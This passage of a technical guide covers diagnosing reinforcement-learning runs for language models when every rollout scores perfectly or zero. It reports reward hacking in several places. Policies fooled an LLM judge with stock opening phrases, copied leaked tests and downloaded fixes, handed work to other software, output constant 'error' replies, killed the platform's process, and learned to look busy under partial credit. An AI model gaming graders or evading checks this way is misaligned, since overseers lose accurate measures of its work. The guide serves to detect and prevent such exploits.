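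In a second, less clear-cut example, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food that they could sense only underfoot, so the researchers assumed that even the best would take one step past the end and lose a little score. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly where the trail ended. The collection treats this as an elegant solution, which it is if the task was to follow that one trail. But the organism would probably fail on a trail of a different length, which matters if the task was to follow trails in general.

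### The same reply to every question

A language-model judge produced universal success in a failed training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The run led to the tests with symbols and stock phrases that Gupta and Joshi report. A 7-billion-parameter policy was learning to answer questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved rapidly away from its starting model. The judge kept approving the responses even though the policy had stopped answering the questions and was writing only a short phrase of the kind that normally introduces a solution.

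After the run, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 questions that were not in the training set. One phrase made up 94% of the replies, and 13 phrases of this kind made up 99%. None of these phrases contains an answer, so the policy's true accuracy was below 1%, although the judge's scores implied about 90%.

A held-out evaluation therefore needs new questions and a different grader, such as exact comparison with the reference answer or a person reading a sample. The same judge would repeat its mistakes on the new questions, and in this case its scores would have seemed to confirm the success.

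Reply length was a useful warning here, but training that works as intended may also shorten responses, for example when the reward includes a length limit. Variety often falls in ordinary runs too. In the early experiments of *DAPO*, the responses in some groups became nearly identical as training went on, and the researchers changed the limit on probability increases to keep them varied. It helps to compare replies to different tasks, because a policy that has mastered arithmetic may answer one question the same way eight times, but its answers to two different questions should differ. The share of all tasks that get the single most common reply is easy to compute. Here it was 94%, which would have revealed the collapse without any knowledge of the right answers. For tasks with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, this share should be compared with how often each answer is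 correct.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response, though they have only partial evidence. When they removed the question from the prompt of the same 72-billion-parameter judge, the average share of empty phrases and symbols it accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general reasoning set. Asking the judge to reason step by step and vote five times lowered the rate to 34.5% on the general set but raised it to 95.5% on grade-school mathematics.

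Training the judge on counterexamples was more reliable. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a smaller judge's training data. The judge's average acceptance rate on the ten phrases and symbols fell to 0.1%. Most of those tests used variants of a known trick, so the result is weaker evidence about undiscovered tricks.

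### Answers left in the environment

A correct grader gives full marks to a correct answer even if the model copied it from a leak, so leaks are hard to detect from the scores. They also seem to be common. In the Avalon-M1 training run, 60 environments returned some form of the reference to the model, usually in the feedback after a failed attempt, in extra data attached to a tool's result, or in an error message. For example, SWE-rebench V2, a set of software-repair tasks, listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission and showed whether it had passed. Zarov and colleagues changed the feedback to give only correctness, scores and counts.

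Other leaks came from the code's history. A designer may create a task by putting back a bug that a program's developers have already fixed. In one set of tasks, the bug was an unsaved change, so one standard command restored the working version. Two other sets included the project's full history, which contained the later fix. In a fourth, the solution was still on the main branch for 519 of 2,698 tasks.

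When the team closed one route, the policy often found another. It downloaded published fixes after the team had removed the later history from the sandbox. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect rewards, so the policy earned at most eight by its own work. Most tasks in that set were still far from solved, which shows that a leak can account for most of the perfect scores long before every rollout gets one.

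Fresh test inputs don't catch this kind of leak. A stored table of answers fails when the inputs change, as with the C compiler, but a downloaded fix is a real fix and should pass any fair test. Fresh inputs also miss programs that hand their work to existing software. One task in Avalon-M1 was to write a version of the database server Redis in the programming language Rust. One submission was a short Rust program that started a server written in Python, which would have handled new database queries correctly.

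Testing for a leak requires running the same policy on the same tasks again with the suspected route closed. If its score drops sharply, the earlier success depended on that route. Cutting off the whole network can give a false alarm, because a legitimate solution may need to install a package. Zarov and colleagues instead filter individual requests, so that the policy can reach public packages but not the code of the task's own project. The filter must be set carefully, because the public service that distributes packages for the Go language also supplies later versions of the projects the policy is supposed to repair.

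### Tasks that the policy has seen before

Repetition can produce perfect scores even when the grader works correctly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes training on 30 prompts, including harmful requests the policy should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. With eight prompts per step over 300 steps, each prompt comes up about 300 × 8/30 = 80 times. Once the policy refuses a harmful request on all eight attempts, that prompt stops contributing to the update, which then comes mostly from the few prompts with mixed results.

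GRPO showed no learning on the 30 prompts, so the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000, and then it did learn. At the same rate, each prompt in the larger set would come up only 2.4 times. The paper did not report how many groups were unanimous, so saturation is only a plausible explanation for the failure. Success on just 30 prompts is also weak evidence of a general skill, because a policy can learn a suitable response to each one separately.

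If the policy memorised a task before reinforcement learning began, the score is high from the start. Scoring the starting model shows how much of the success was already there, but it can't distinguish memory from skill. To tell them apart, someone has to change the details the policy might recognise. Zarov and colleagues did this in an insurance simulator based on historical storms, where a policy that recognised the year would know which storms were coming. They shifted the storm data slightly so that no season was identifiable.

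A policy can also learn a pattern in the order of the tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which simulated creatures had to learn from experience which objects were edible. Some high-scoring neural networks evolved to ignore almost all of their visual input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing its previous choice. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. Testing with new objects in the old order would not have exposed it, so a fresh test set should change the order as well as the content.

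### Many rollouts at one exact score

A score below the maximum is also suspicious when many rollouts share it. In the WebAssembly task, printing "error" for every program earned 28.74 points, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

A rough calculation shows why such a cluster stands out. Suppose a score counts passes on n independent tests, each with pass probability q. The most likely single score then has a probability of about

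$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n q(1-q)}}.$$

For 100 tests and a pass probability of 0.75, this share is 9%, and differences in quality between rollouts would usually lower it. In the WebAssembly task, it was 24%. Real tests aren't independent, since one missing feature can make many fail together, so a large cluster is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

A cluster can stop learning well below the maximum score, because all eight rollouts in a group get the same score if they all print "error". If seven print "error" and the eighth is a genuine but unfinished interpreter worth 20 points, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Training then pushes the policy away from the only rollout that attempted the task. A genuine program has to score more than 28.74 to get a higher advantage than the constant answer.

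Zarov and colleagues think a large cluster at one exact score usually indicates a constant answer, but it can have other causes. A suite of five tests allows only six different scores, so some clustering is inevitable. If nearly every rollout scores 0.98 on a suite of 50 tests, one test may have a wrong expected result, which would make 0.98 the highest score a correct program can get.

Scoring a constant answer and the reference solution distinguishes most of these cases. If the constant answer gets exactly the cluster's score, constant answers are the likely cause. If the reference solution gets that score, a test is probably broken. If neither does, the next step is to check which tests the clustered rollouts pass. Genuine attempts that all stop at the same missing feature should pass the same tests but contain different code.

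### Checking universal success in order

When all or nearly all rollouts now get perfect scores, the steps below can be followed in order, starting with the logs and ending with the decision about the tasks.

1. Split the scores by environment, using the groups as they were before any filter. If all environments reach 1 at the same step, the likely place for a fault is code that they share, such as the answer parser or the clipping of the total. If only one environment does so, its grader and files come first. The split should continue down to individual tasks, because an environment at 0.95 may contain a few tasks with a leak and many that the policy solves honestly.

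2. Read the top rollouts. When hundreds tie at 1, choosing the first three is arbitrary, so it is better to draw them at random. If a tenth of the perfect rollouts cheat, a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The reader should look for replies that would fit any task, commands that reach outside the task's files, and programs that leave the work to other software.

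3. Rerun the successful rollouts on fresh cases. A program can run on new inputs in a clean sandbox. An answer to a single question has no other use, so there the policy has to answer new questions, and a trusted grader has to score them. If it solves 200 new questions out of 200, its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Tasks with a possible leak also need the rerun with the route closed.

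4. Score a trivial policy with the live grader, even if the grader passed this test before training. A protection can exist in the code and still not work. The Redis environment had a sandbox that should have stopped the Rust program from starting Python, but the sandbox failed to start, and the grader silently ran the program without it. A trivial answer can also get full marks from a test that runs exactly as written. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an algorithm repaired a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, because the test checked only that no numbers were out of order. If a trivial policy scores near 1, someone has to repair the grader and return to a copy of the model from before the exploit spread. Training the current model further may not help, because it may no longer produce the honest attempts that the repaired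 grader would reward.

5. Retire the tasks as solved only after they have passed the other four checks. Keeping them in training has little benefit. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved on either all or none of 512 attempts, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates. Tasks that the policy solves almost every time still give some signal, but at a high price. According to Bay and Yearick, a group needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) rollouts to come within a fraction ε of the update that an unlimited group would give. For ε = 10%, that is 5 rollouts at a success rate of 50%, 26 at 95% and 126 at 99%. A small sample of retired tasks should stay in the regular evaluations, since later training on other tasks can make the policy worse at these.

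## What does it mean when every rollout gets zero?

When every rollout gets zero, a useful test is to run a reference solution through the live grader, in the same format the policy must use. If the solution also scores zero, the fault is in the grader, its environment or the task. If it gets full marks, the next step is to read the policy's outputs.

Checking when the zeros began helps narrow down the cause. Zeros from the first step usually come from the tasks or the setup, but if scores were healthy before they dropped to zero, something has changed.

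| Zeros begin | Explanation | What the rollouts look like | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the first step | Tasks too hard | Complete attempts with varied wrong answers | The reference solution passes, and success stays rare over hundreds of further attempts |
| At the first step | Answer format never matched | Right answers in the wrong layout, or text cut off before the answer | Grade the reference solution in the layout the policy uses |
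| At the first step | Broken task | Guesses about an empty question or a missing file | The reference solution fails, or the prompt lacks something needed to solve the task |
| At the first step | Wrong reference answer | Many rollouts agree on one answer | Solve the task independently |
| Suddenly | Grader outage | No change | The reference solution fails on every task that uses the grader |
| Suddenly | Changed parser | No change | Regrade saved successes with the old and new parsers |
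| Suddenly | Full disk | No change, or errors when saving files | Grade the reference solution on each machine and check the free space |
| Suddenly | Collapsed policy | Very short, repetitive or garbled text | Saved successes still pass, and an earlier copy of the model still scores |

Luck can't explain a sudden drop to zero unless the policy's success rate was already close to zero. At a success rate of 5%, about one in 250 billion batches of 512 independent rollouts would contain no successes. At 0.5%, about 8% of batches would contain none.

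### Following a reference solution through the system

The reference solution has to be submitted and graded in the same way as a rollout. For the median task, that means putting the correct function in the usual code block after some reasoning, submitting it through the same tool, and grading it on the machines that serve the run. Calling the grading function directly would skip the parser, and grading on a laptop wouldn't reveal a full disk on the server.

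If the reference solution passes, the next test after a sudden drop is to regrade saved rollouts that used to succeed. The saved rollouts may fail even though the reference passes, for example because a new parser rejects a layout the policy has learned. If they pass too, the policy has probably changed, and sampling an earlier copy of the model can confirm this.

Verma describes such a collapse in his first run on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Within 30 steps the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens, while the job kept running without an error. The order of events in the log helps identify the cause. If the outputs became short or repetitive before the score fell, the policy is more likely the cause. The grader is more likely the cause if the score fell first and the outputs looked the same as before.

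A new task has no old successes to regrade, so Verma first checks whether the rollouts finish before the length cap, whether the parser finds an answer in them, and whether scores vary within any group. He does this before changing the learning rate because, in his experience, most first runs fail for mechanical reasons.

Even if a reference solution passes, the environment may still be at fault. In the Avalon-M1 run, 23 environment repositories needed fixes for a category of problems that includes blocking honest programs and hiding results. In 24 repositories, an ungraded input could end the episode. A policy that made a small mistake when submitting would presumably have had no second chance, so it would have looked unable to do the task.

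### How little eight zeros prove

Suppose the policy solves a task with probability p. It then fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all scoring zero | Largest compatible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
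| 1,024 | 0.3% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. A policy that gets zero on all eight rollouts in a group could still solve the task almost one time in three. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of Big-Math problems, but even some of these may be problems it would solve about one time in 22.

Pooling attempts from different tasks gives a limit only on the average success rate across those tasks. If 128 tasks produce eight zeros each, the 1,024 zeros limit that average to about 0.3%. One of the tasks could still have a success rate of 31%, because that would raise the average by only 0.24 points.

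Selecting tasks because every rollout scored zero can also make solvable tasks look impossible. If the policy solves each of 1,000 tasks 20% of the time, about 168 of them will score zero on all eight rollouts by chance. Someone who deletes these tasks as impossible loses useful training data. Sampling another eight rollouts for each of them would reduce the list to about 28.

### When every rollout agrees on the answer

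When a task is too hard, attempts tend to fail in different ways. So if eight rollouts give the same answer to an open question and all score zero, the reference answer may be wrong.

Agreement is a reason to check the key, though it isn't proof. Suppose 2% of tasks have wrong keys, and that on such a task the policy finds the true answer 90% of the time. All eight rollouts then agree on it in 43% of groups. Suppose also that on 1% of the tasks with correct keys, all eight rollouts make the same mistake. The probability that the key is wrong, given unanimous agreement and zero reward, is

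$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.43}{0.02 \times 0.43 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 47\%.$$

Eight identical answers raise the probability of the suspected error from 2% to about 50%. The task is therefore well worth reviewing by hand, but an automatic correction would be wrong about half the time.

Agreement among rollouts is weaker evidence of a wrong key when the question has few possible answers or when training has made the policy's outputs less varied. If the policy gives the same reply to unrelated questions, it has collapsed, and its agreement carries no information about the key. The agreed answer may also match the key but use different notation, which means the comparison is at fault. Once these explanations are ruled out, a person, an exact calculation or an unrelated model can check the key by solving the task without seeing it. Replacing the key with the majority answer would reward any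 mistake the policy makes consistently.

While every rollout scores zero, a wrong answer key only wastes computation. The damage starts when a rollout happens to give the key's wrong answer. If 1% of rollouts do so, 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one. The trainer then strongly reinforces that answer, as it does a rare exploit, and pushes the policy away from the correct one. The wrong answer can spread until a task that once showed all zeros shows perfect scores, even though the policy's reasoning may contradict the answer it submits.

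### Right answers that the grader rejects

Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500. If those rejections were random, the checker would reject every answer in a group of eight correct ones about once in 70 million groups. Universal zeros on a task the policy can solve therefore suggest a systematic cause, such as a layout or notation the checker never accepts.

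Strict parsers are a common cause of all-zero rewards, and the strictness is sometimes deliberate. Verma, for example, accepts only answers in the agreed box. His sample code also rejects any response with more than one box, so a policy that boxes an intermediate result as well as the correct final answer gets no credit. If it does this every time, the log shows the same zeros as it would for a policy that can't do the mathematics.

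Training can recover from such zeros if the policy produces the accepted format often enough. If one correct answer in eight uses it, the grader rewards that answer and the policy can learn the format. The other correct answers get the same negative advantage as wrong ones, so training discourages their good reasoning along with their bad format until the accepted format becomes more common. If no rollout uses the accepted format, the reward doesn't show that another format would succeed.

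Verma suggests logging a sample of rejected answers that look correct. A random sample of all zeros is also useful, because it can be used to estimate the share of zeros that are wrong. If a reader finds that 3 of 50 rejected answers are right, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17%. In a run with a mean reward of 0.4 and no wrongly accepted answers, a 6% share means the grader rejects 36 right answers for every 400 it accepts, so it accepts about 92% of right answers. The sample should come from many tasks, because the false zeros may be concentrated in a few.

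### Recording a failure as zero, retrying or dropping it

Sometimes a rollout gets no grade because the sandbox runs out of memory, the server stalls, or a language-model judge replies without a verdict. Zarov and colleagues fixed failures that ended whole sessions in 49 environment repositories and language-model grader failures, such as time-outs and overlong inputs, in 11. Misgrading and broken tasks affected 34. The categories overlap, and each repository counts once per category however many rollouts it spoiled, so the counts measure how widespread the faults were but not how many scores were wrong.

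Some tasks in published collections were unusable before any policy attempted them. R2E-Gym included software problems with empty statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked the reference programs, or "oracles", that they needed.

How a missing grade is handled changes what the policy learns. For example, a group of eight might have three correct programs and five wrong ones, and the grader might crash on one of the correct ones.

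| Treatment of the crash | Two correct programs with a grade | Correct program whose grading crashed | Five wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry that succeeds | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Recorded as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Dropped from the group | +1.58 | – | −0.63 |

Recording the crash as zero pushes the policy away from a correct program. If crashes are equally likely for all programs, this mostly slows learning, because correct programs still get a higher average reward than wrong ones. The harm is greater when the crash rate depends on what the policy does.

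Even a fault that occurs at random can affect some behaviours more than others, because longer sessions give it more time to occur. Suppose the fault ends 10% of the running sessions each hour, and those sessions score zero. Without the fault, a careful method that takes five hours would succeed 70% of the time, and a hasty one that takes one hour would succeed 50% of the time. With the fault, only about 59% of the careful sessions finish, so their recorded success rate is 41%. For the hasty sessions, 90% finish and the recorded rate is 45%, so training favours the worse method. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, because the expected scores are in the wrong order. Avalon-M1's episodes could last more than five hours, and Zarov and colleagues conclude that false zeros correlate with behaviour and so bias learning.

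Dropping the lost sessions restores the right order in this example, because the surviving sessions succeed 70% and 50% of the time. The careful method still contributes less to each update, since more of its sessions are missing.

But dropping ungraded attempts creates a different bias when bad attempts cause the grading failures. Suppose a kind of program is right 20% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong versions crash the sandbox. Of 100 attempts, 20 pass, 20 fail, and 60 crash and are dropped, so the success rate among graded attempts is 50%. Crashed attempts also avoid the negative advantage that an ordinary failure would receive, so training can make crashes more common.

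For this reason, Zarov and colleagues rejected a safeguard that would have stopped grading with an error whenever the isolated area for running submissions failed to start. An agent could have avoided being graded by disabling the isolation, so they record the failure alongside the result instead. The risk was realistic because some agents probed the platform in ways that ended their own sessions, for example by killing its main process.

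If the software saved the submission, grading it again is usually best because this doesn't change the attempt. Repeating the whole rollout is less faithful to the original because the new attempt may use a different method. If long sessions fail more often, the replacements will also be shorter on average than the sessions they replace.

The grading software should retry only when the judge returns no verdict. If it also retries after a zero, wrong answers get extra chances to pass. A judge that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers would accept 71% of them at least once in three tries, if its errors were independent. Zarov and colleagues limited the number of retries and graded what they could with deterministic rules before calling a language model.

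If repeated grading still gives no result, running the reference solution on the same machine can help identify the cause. If it passes while the policy's submission crashes every time, the submission probably caused the crash, and zero is a fair score, provided the policy had been given the memory and time limits. If the reference solution crashes too, the machine or the grader is at fault, and the rollout should be left out. Counting dropped rollouts by cause and by task keeps frequent crashes from going unnoticed.

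### What happens when a reward function returns nothing

Verma warns that if a reward function returns None, Python's value for "nothing", the trainer silently scores the rollout as 0. This is partly right for TRL, a widely used open-source training library. The April 2026 version of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* converts None to NaN and skips NaN values when adding the components. If every component is NaN, the total is 0, and it enters the group's average like any other score.

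When every component of a rollout's reward is missing, the trainer logs a warning with the first such rollout it finds in the batch. If only some components are missing, it doesn't log this warning. Suppose the hidden tests for the median function crash and return None, while the format component returns 1. With the earlier weights, the total is 0.1, the same as for a program that fails its tests.

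According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the trainer ignores None and uses only the reward functions that apply to a rollout. This is accurate when a score is missing for the whole group. For example, an accuracy reward from Hugging Face returns None if it can't parse the reference answer. If this is the only component, all eight rollouts get a total of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the trainer in effect skips the task. But if only one of the eight scores is missing, the trainer treats it as an ordinary 0.

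With other reward scales, that 0 can be a good score. An example in the documentation gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If seven rollouts fail and the eighth has no score, the eighth's total of 0 is the highest in the group, and its advantage is about +2.5. The trainer then reinforces whatever led to the missing score about as strongly as it would reinforce a lone success.

The same code has a second mode, which normalises each component before adding them. In this mode, a missing component contributes 0 after normalisation, which is the group average. If there is only one component, a rollout without a score is therefore neither reinforced nor penalised. Changing how the code combines components thus also changes how it treats missing scores.

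The documentation's example contains a label mismatch that would cause universal zeros. Its data label programming tasks "code", but the programming reward function checks for "coding". Both the mathematics and programming functions therefore return None for every programming task, and each of these rollouts gets a total of 0. Running a correct program through the trainer's reward calculation would reveal the mistake, because it would also get 0.

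TRL's logs can also show whether scores are missing. The average for each reward function leaves out missing scores, while the average total counts them as 0. With one reward function and a weight of 1, the two averages should match if no scores are missing. If the function's average is 0.60 and the average total is 0.45, a quarter of the scores are missing.

Verma's remedy is to treat any None as a fatal error during development. That is too strict for a mixture of tasks, because reward functions in TRL normally return None when they don't apply. Requiring at least one valid correctness score for each rollout is more practical. The code should also distinguish a missing answer from a missing grade. Verma's parser returns None when it finds no box, and the code must convert this to 0 before it reaches TRL, because the policy caused the failure.

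Training systems can also exclude a rollout explicitly. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a multiplier for each sample's loss, which is 0 for an invalid sample. But a rollout removed from the loss may still count toward the group average. TRL, for example, can exclude rollouts that hit the length cap from the loss, but it still uses their rewards to compute the average. In a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and four truncated zeros, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.58. Without the truncated rollouts, it would get −1.

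### When the tasks really are too hard

If the grader and the tasks are sound, more attempts per task may be enough to produce some successes. At a 1% success rate, 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 47% of groups of 64. The larger groups require eight times as many attempts, so this is practical only for a few valuable tasks.

Choosing tasks that the policy sometimes solves takes less compute. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, and the reward was exactly zero in about 70% of the steps. He was ready to stop the run until he looked at the other steps, where the mean reward was 0.48.

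Those two figures show that the problems differed greatly in difficulty. If all the problems had the same success rate, a 70% chance of eight zeros would imply a rate of 4.4%, and the steps with any success would average about 0.15. With more than eight rollouts per step, that average would be even lower. A mean of 0.48 suggests that the model solved some problems about half the time and others almost never. Sampling the problems it solved about half the time more often would have produced more learning with the same amount of compute.

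*Prompt replay* (2026) tests a method of this kind, which stores the prompts with the strongest expected learning signal and mixes them with new ones later in training. The method greatly reduced the number of unanimous groups and reached high accuracy sooner, but final accuracy was about the same as without it. Because the stored prompts are ones the policy already solves sometimes, the method doesn't directly help with tasks that always score zero.

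Automatic environment selection can also hide faults. The Avalon-M1 trainer samples environments according to how fast their scores are changing. If an environment has returned only zeros from the start, its scores aren't changing, so the trainer would tend to select it less often, whether its tasks are too hard or its grader is broken.

A stronger starting model helps if it moves the success rate into a useful range. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 5% increases the share of eight-rollout groups that contain both successes and failures from 0.8% to 34%. Sampling a few hundred rollouts from each candidate model on the actual training tasks can show whether this is likely before a full run.

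Another option is to learn directly from a stronger model. Verma proposes on-policy distillation, in which the policy attempts the task and a teacher model supplies probabilities for every token. The policy can learn from these even if its attempt fails. His evidence for the method is weak. After he corrected the evaluation, a model trained this way scored 90.5% on 200 school mathematics problems, but its starting model scored 89.5%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. He recommends the method for software repair but doesn't claim to have shown that it works there.

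### Partial credit that only rewards activity

Partial credit replaces a pass-or-fail reward with a graded score, so two failed attempts can get different scores. The score can measure how many correct items an answer includes when a question has several, or how much the chosen area overlaps the right one when the task is to locate an object in a picture. This keeps learning going as long as a higher score means the attempt is closer to a solution.

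In Verma's SWE-bench runs, a 14-billion-parameter model had to fix bugs by issuing commands in a sandbox. At first, it earned a reward only if the tests passed.

| Run | Main changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SW1 | Pass-or-fail reward, no drift penalty | Outputs collapsed within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Drift penalty and a method that keeps outputs varied | The run survived, but its reward was sparse and noisy |
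| SW3 | Stronger versions of both | Stable outputs, but the reward declined |
| SW4 | Partial credit and a different way of averaging the loss | First stable reward, then overfitting |
| SW5 | About 280 to 300 tasks and a constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | Lower, gradually falling learning rate and stronger limits on change | Stable to step 146, with no new bugs solved |

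Verma presents the series as changing one setting per run, but several runs changed more than one, so the series can't isolate the effect of partial credit. He also attributes the first collapse to the model avoiding a task it couldn't solve. Groups with only zeros can't cause the collapse by themselves, since they produce no update and the run had no drift penalty. The push towards short outputs probably came from the few groups with mixed scores.

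Partial credit removed the groups in which every rollout scored zero. But it rewarded response length, the number of commands, the output they produced and the presence of a code change, none of which requires progress on the bug. The mean reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and at the end only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

Little of the reward depended on repairs. The highest reward was about 0.37, so the rollouts that passed a test contributed at most 0.05 × 0.37, or about 0.019, to the mean. That is roughly a tenth of the total, and the rest came from rollouts that passed no test.

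Verma concludes that the partial credit helped stability but taught the model to look busy. He also reports that in one case, simple rewards after every turn lowered an agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where small components can dominate the reward, as they did in the ALFWorld runs.

Counting passed tests is closer to the goal, but it needs a baseline. If 95 of a project's 100 tests already pass before the bug is fixed, a policy that does nothing earns 0.95. Credit should depend on the five tests that fail before the repair, with a deduction for breaking any of the others. Even then, the score may stay at zero until most of the repair is complete.

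Scoring incomplete versions of the reference solution can test partial credit before training. If the correct repair has three edits, the score should generally fall as they are removed one at a time. These scores can be compared with that of a trivial policy that only reads files, runs the tests repeatedly and adds a harmless comment. If the trivial policy scores higher than a repair with two of the three edits, the partial credit will teach the wrong behaviour. Some bugs need all their edits before anything improves. For those, an easier version of the task with two edits already in place gives the policy a better chance of a real success.

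## How should alarms be set while a run is under way?

A training run can last for days, so software has to monitor the scores between human inspections. How it responds should depend on whether a healthy run could produce the same observation. A pass rate of 1.3 can't occur if the code works, so the software can act at once. A jump in perfect scores may be real learning, so a person should check it before the software stops the run.

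| Observation | Could a healthy run produce it? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An infinite or NaN reward | No, unless the objective allows it, as log-wealth does | Withhold the rollout and quarantine the environment |
| A score above the formula's maximum | No | Withhold the rollout and quarantine the environment |
| Two final results for one session | No | Withhold the rollout and quarantine the environment |
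| A saved rollout gets a new score from the same version of a deterministic grader | No | Stop every environment that uses the grader |
| A kernel that beats the hardware limit | Rarely, if the limit is wrong | Withhold the score and check both |
| More all-perfect or all-zero groups than usual | Yes | Inspect |
| A fall in the mean reward or its spread | Yes | Inspect |

The first four rows are hard rules and the last two are statistical signs. Quarantining an environment means stopping training on its tasks while the others continue. If several environments break the same hard rule at the same time, the fault is probably in shared code, and the whole run should stop.

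The rule about final results catches faults that a range check misses. In Avalon-M1, up to nine agents work on one task, and the trainer uses their total reward. If the system accepts two final submissions worth 0.4 each, the total is 0.8, which passes a range check. Zarov and colleagues searched for sessions with more than one final result and for results accepted after the final one. They added a latch to stop repeat submissions from being graded, and it was adopted in 48 environments.

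Hard rules can also be wrong. One of the team's checks compares the files used for grading with a list made at setup. It repeats the comparison before blocking anything and doesn't store the result, so one bad reading isn't enough to block a session. Their network filter has a mode that logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. Any new hard rule can start in a log-only mode like this for a few days.

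### What to record

The software should keep separate figures for each environment and each reward component.

| Record | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Number of rollouts and groups | Shows whether a mean of 0 comes from 8 rollouts or 800 |
| Minimum and maximum raw score | Reveals a single impossible value that would barely move the mean |
| Mean score and average spread within groups | Shows drift and the strength of the training signal |
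| Share of all-perfect groups and share of all-zero groups | Distinguishes solved tasks from failed ones |
| Grading errors, by cause | Distinguishes a missing grade from a bad attempt |
| Version of the grader and parser | Distinguishes a change in the code from a change in the policy |

Verma also saves the text of each rollout, its tool calls, and whether it was cut off. The text lets him regrade old rollouts after changing the reward code. If the full log is too large, he suggests saving only a sample of training rollouts. The minimum and maximum scores should still be computed from every rollout, because if ten rollouts in a batch have impossible scores, a 1% sample misses all ten about 90% of the time.

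The version matters most when people repair graders during the run. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during their run, and many of these could have shifted an environment's scores. An alarm should therefore compare scores only with earlier scores from the same version.

### Averages and filters that hide a fault

Suppose that 147 environments contribute equally to batches of 512 rollouts, and each has a mean reward of 0.5. If one environment's grader starts returning only zeros, the overall mean falls by 0.5/147, or 0.0034. Chance alone moves the batch mean by about 0.02. Even if nothing else changed, it would take about 380 steps of averaging for the drop to reach three standard errors.

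The environment's own record shows the fault much sooner. With groups of eight, a new group arrives about every 2.3 steps. If the policy normally solves every task half the time, two all-zero groups in a row have a probability of about 1 in 65,000, and the fault would produce them within about five steps. Detection takes longer if the policy always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Each group then counts as a single observation, so it takes ten all-zero groups in a row, or 23 steps, for the probability to fall to about 1 in 1,000.

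Discarding unanimous groups before computing the statistics can hide both outages and universal success. The table shows 100 groups before and during an outage that sets all scores to zero in a random 40% of groups.

| | Before the outage | During the outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-zero groups | 30 | 58 |
| Mixed groups, with a mean of 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| All-perfect groups | 20 | 12 |
| Mean over all groups | 0.45 | 0.27 |
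| Mean after discarding unanimous groups | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The filtered mean doesn't change. The number of remaining groups falls, but if the trainer samples replacements until the batch is full, that number doesn't reveal the problem either.

### What training libraries report

TRL logs a metric called `reward_std` by default, as von Csefalvay explains in *The post-training instrument cluster* (2026), a practitioner's blog post. He considers the spread of scores within groups the most important thing to watch in GRPO, ahead of the loss and the mean reward. His sample code warns when `reward_std` falls below 0.05. With scores of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, a mixed group has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so by the time the average falls below 0.05, at most 15% of groups are mixed and the rest have stopped contributing. The threshold also depends on the reward's scale and would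 be far too low for scores out of 100. The code also fits a trend to the last 50 values, which can give an earlier warning.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026) describes two figures for training diffusion models, which generate images. One is the share of groups with no spread, `zero_std_ratio`, and the other is the average spread, `std_mean`. The page says that a share persistently above, for example, 0.5 indicates saturation or badly chosen difficulty. That threshold doesn't transfer well to language models. In the standard mathematics run by Yu and colleagues, the share was already 53.6% early in training, so the alarm would have been on from the start.

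The page also says that the average spread usually declines before the share of groups with zero spread rises sharply. This is plausible for continuous scores, because their spread can shrink to almost nothing without reaching zero. Neither figure shows whether a zero-spread group has all perfect scores or all zeros, which is why Verma logs the shares of all-perfect and all-zero groups separately.

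A small artificial batch can show how any library computes its figures. It needs four groups of eight rollouts: one where every reward is 1, one where every reward is 0, and two with two successes each.

| How the library computes its figures | Mean | Standard deviation | Unanimous share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering, averaged over groups | 0.375 | 0.22 | 50% |
| Before filtering, over the whole batch | 0.375 | 0.48 | 50% |
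| After filtering | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0% |

The standard deviations are slightly larger if the library divides by n − 1 instead of n. The second row shows why the spread should be measured within groups. If half the groups were all ones and the rest all zeros, the spread over the batch would be 0.5, the largest possible, even though no group would produce an update.

### How many false alarms to expect

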